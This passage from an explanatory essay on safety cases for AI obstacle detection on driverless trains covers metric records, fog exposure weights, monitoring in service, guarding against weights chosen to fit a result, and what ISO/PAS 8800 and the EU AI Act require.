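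A regional train runs at night, in snow and through tunnels, and each of these conditions needs its own goals, evidence and assumptions. If experts already find the argument for a small ODD hard to check, a full safety case for a train could be too long for anyone to review as a whole. SMIRK runs in a simulator, so its robustness evidence also depends on the assumption that synthetic images can stand for real ones, which safe.trAIn could not support.

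### A record for one metric

One way to keep a long argument manageable is to give every metric a short record in the same format and refer to these records from the GSN tree. The record below is for the invented train, and its figures are also invented.

| Field | Entry | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The train hits a person because the system reports them too late or not at all | Before the test |
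| Condition | Fog with a visibility of 400 metres to 1 kilometre, at up to 100 km/h | Before the test |
| Exposure source | Ten years of hourly visibility readings from two weather stations near the line, which put 4% of operating hours in such fog | Before the test |
| Assumption | People are on the track about as often per hour in fog as in other weather | Before the test |
| Weight | 4% of demands, with a plausible range of 2% to 7% | Before the test |
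| Metric | Share of approaches on which the system reports the person before the braking point, at the confidence threshold used in service | Before the test |
| Metrics rejected | Recall over frames, because successive frames are not separate demands. Mean performance under corruption, because good results in rain could hide poor ones in fog | Before the test |
| Threshold | At least 97%, to be shown with 95% confidence by 99 approaches without a miss | Before the test |
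| Result | No miss in 99 approaches, on 14 foggy days and with 60 different outfits | After the test |
| Reopen if | More than 7% of demands occur in such fog, the system misses anyone in fog, the software or a sensor changes, or the train moves to another line | Before the test |

The threshold is stricter than the 95% in the GSN example because the exposure estimate is uncertain. With a limit of 3% misses in fog and the other limits unchanged, the PFD stays below 1% as long as fog accounts for at most about 7.2% of demands. This covers the whole plausible range of exposure but requires 40 more approaches.

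The assumption is the most important entry because it connects the weather data, which are recorded in hours, to the weight, which is based on demands. Without it, a reader would probably mistake the 4% for a measured share of demands.

Developers also need to record any disturbance they leave out, because otherwise a later reader can't tell whether they considered it or forgot it. The next record covers adversarial patterns on obstacles, a disturbance whose relevance is disputed.

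| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation left out | A printed pattern on an obstacle that makes the camera's detector overlook it |
| Hazard | The train hits the obstacle without braking |
| Reason | At the braking distance, the pattern covers too few pixels to have much effect, and a grey tarpaulin would be an easier way to hide the obstacle |
| Assumptions | The laser scanner checks the track independently, and nobody can tamper with the trains overnight |
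| Evidence | Calculation of the pattern's size in the image, tests of the scanner alone, and the depot's security plan |
| Strongest counter-argument | The lack of known attacks proves little, because hardly any driverless regional trains are running |
| Approved by | Named experts in safety, AI and railways, at least one of them from outside the company |
| Reopen if | Trains stand overnight at an open station, someone publishes a pattern that works at long range, or anyone interferes with a camera on a train with the same software |

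This record would satisfy VR3.1, but it also gives the operator a condition for reopening to watch for. A timetable planner who decides to leave a train overnight at a rural terminus has no reason to consider the neural network, so the operator has to build that condition into its own procedures, for example as a question on the form for changing where trains are parked.

### When operating data contradict the estimate

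The weights in a safety case are forecasts that will eventually be tested against service data. Suppose a fleet of 100 trains meets 200 people on the track in two years, 22 of them in fog, compared with an expected 8. The observed share is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 16%, so the true share is probably above the planned range.

If weather records still show fog in 4% of operating hours, the assumption was wrong, and people are on the track about three times as often per hour in fog as in other weather. This may be because fog on this line usually forms around dawn, when schoolchildren take a short cut across the rails.

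If the system only just meets its limits, its PFD is now about 1.1%. To get back to 1%, the developer has to lower the limit for fog from 3% to 2.1%, which takes 142 approaches without a miss instead of 99. If the software hasn't changed, the 99 earlier approaches still count, and the developer needs 43 more. Until these are complete, the trains can run more slowly in fog. A fence across the short cut might reduce the risk sooner than either the extra approaches or the lower speed.

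The operator should take these numbers from an independent source, such as trackside cameras or reports from staff and the police, rather than from the detector's own log, which contains only the people the detector found. If the detector had missed half of the 22 people in fog, the log would show 11 cases in 189, or 6%. That is within the planned range, so the missed detections would make the estimate look correct.

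Hours are easier to monitor than demands. With a visibility sensor on each train, an operator can tell within one winter whether the line is foggier than expected, whereas recording 200 encounters with people on the track takes years. Weiß and colleagues consider monitoring after a system enters service essential for finding safety problems related to the ODD.

Meller and colleagues explain that when developers change a model or one of its parameters, the automated process in safe.trAIn repeats the tests and updates the affected part of the safety case. A new short cut across the track changes neither, so it wouldn't trigger an update unless the exposure estimate were also an input to the process.

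### Whether a record can justify a choice already made

A record can be complete even if its estimates were chosen to justify a decision already made. In the comparison of detectors A and B, B was the better choice only if snow on the lens accounted for more than about 4% of demands, and the data were compatible with any share from 0.03% to 5.4%. A manager who had already ordered B could enter 5% and call it a cautious estimate, while one who preferred A could enter 1%, and both records would be complete.

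Developers can also make this mistake without intending to deceive. Weiß and colleagues report that safe.trAIn's analysis started with metrics that the partners had brought to the project. The researchers then checked which aspects of safety these metrics covered, counting metrics based on similar principles only once. They found few metrics for explainability, so they examined several candidates and asked the partners in an anonymous survey which would be most useful. This is a sensible way to organise a project with 17 partners, and the search for gaps corrected the initial selection. But the process favours metrics that someone has already programmed, and a survey of the partners' preferences doesn't establish which hazard each metric addresses.

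Weiß and colleagues also say there is no established way to judge whether a set of metrics is sufficient. They discussed checking the metrics against a GSN argument, which must be complete first, and against standards, which are too abstract.

Fixing the weights before the test is the most effective protection against choosing them to fit a result. The developer stores the weights, thresholds and number of approaches with a date, preferably with someone outside the project. If there is later a good reason to change a weight, the safety case should give the results for both the old and the new value. Fixing the weights in advance works less well if the developer already knows from earlier trials that B copes well with snow. A range of weights then helps more than a single one. For snow on the lens, the developer should record that the data don't settle the choice between A and B.

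Independent review can catch errors that a date can't, such as a missing condition. The reviewers should estimate the main weights before they see the developer's figures, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already read. They also have to be independent of the project. The TÜV organisations that assessed the safe.trAIn concept took part in the project, which is normal for research, but approving a train would require more independence.

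The developer can also record defeaters in the safety case, which are reasons to doubt a claim or an argument. For the fog test, one defeater might be that all 14 foggy days fell in the same November. The developer either answers it with evidence, such as tests in spring, or leaves it in the case as an accepted doubt with the name of the person who accepted it. Nobody may delete a defeater. If a safety case has none, the assessor should ask whether the developer looked for them.

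A developer determined to mislead could still do so, but would have to falsify dated entries or persuade several people to keep quiet. Fixing the weights early is probably enough in most cases to deal with wishful thinking, which is a more common problem.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act require

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification, not a law. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, a developer following it for a car's AI system produces evidence for the assurance argument in four phases: choosing the AI approach and designing the system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the system. The records above would fit into these phases, since the hazard and condition come from the safety analysis and the result comes from verification.

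The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Other articles require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after the system enters service.

Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and trains. The Act lists motor vehicles and the rail system separately, among products that already have their own approval laws. When the European Commission adopts new technical rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The Act adds a similar instruction to the EU's aviation regulation. The developer of a driverless train therefore has to follow railway law, and Article 15 will affect the train only through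 future railway rules.

Those rules will need to be more specific than the Act. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without any parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, and a provider who follows those standards can presume that its system complies. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by then was a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. The new standards were due in April 2025, but Tamponi and colleagues expected them in early 2026.

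Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can solve the problem. They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images with the same type of neural network. One detects kidney cancer, and its developers tested it against adversarial attacks. The other detects signs of tuberculosis, and its developers trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues count both tests as assessments of robustness, although they measure different things.

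Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose adding standards for each field of application that list the relevant perturbations, their causes and possible countermeasures. The European standards organisations would also maintain a collection of recommended methods, to which providers could contribute. This would help developers who don't know where to start. But a provider could pick the listed method that gives its system the best score, so the standards would have to require providers to justify their choice by referring to the hazards.

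The criticism is right that nobody can check an "appropriate level" of robustness without further information. A single threshold in the Act would be worse, because a miss rate acceptable for an obstacle detector with one demand a year could be disastrous for a system with hundreds of demands a day. Treating vehicles separately may be an advantage, since railway authorities can write rules for the conditions, distances and demands on a railway. They could, for example, require developers to state the share of demands in each condition and the source of that estimate.
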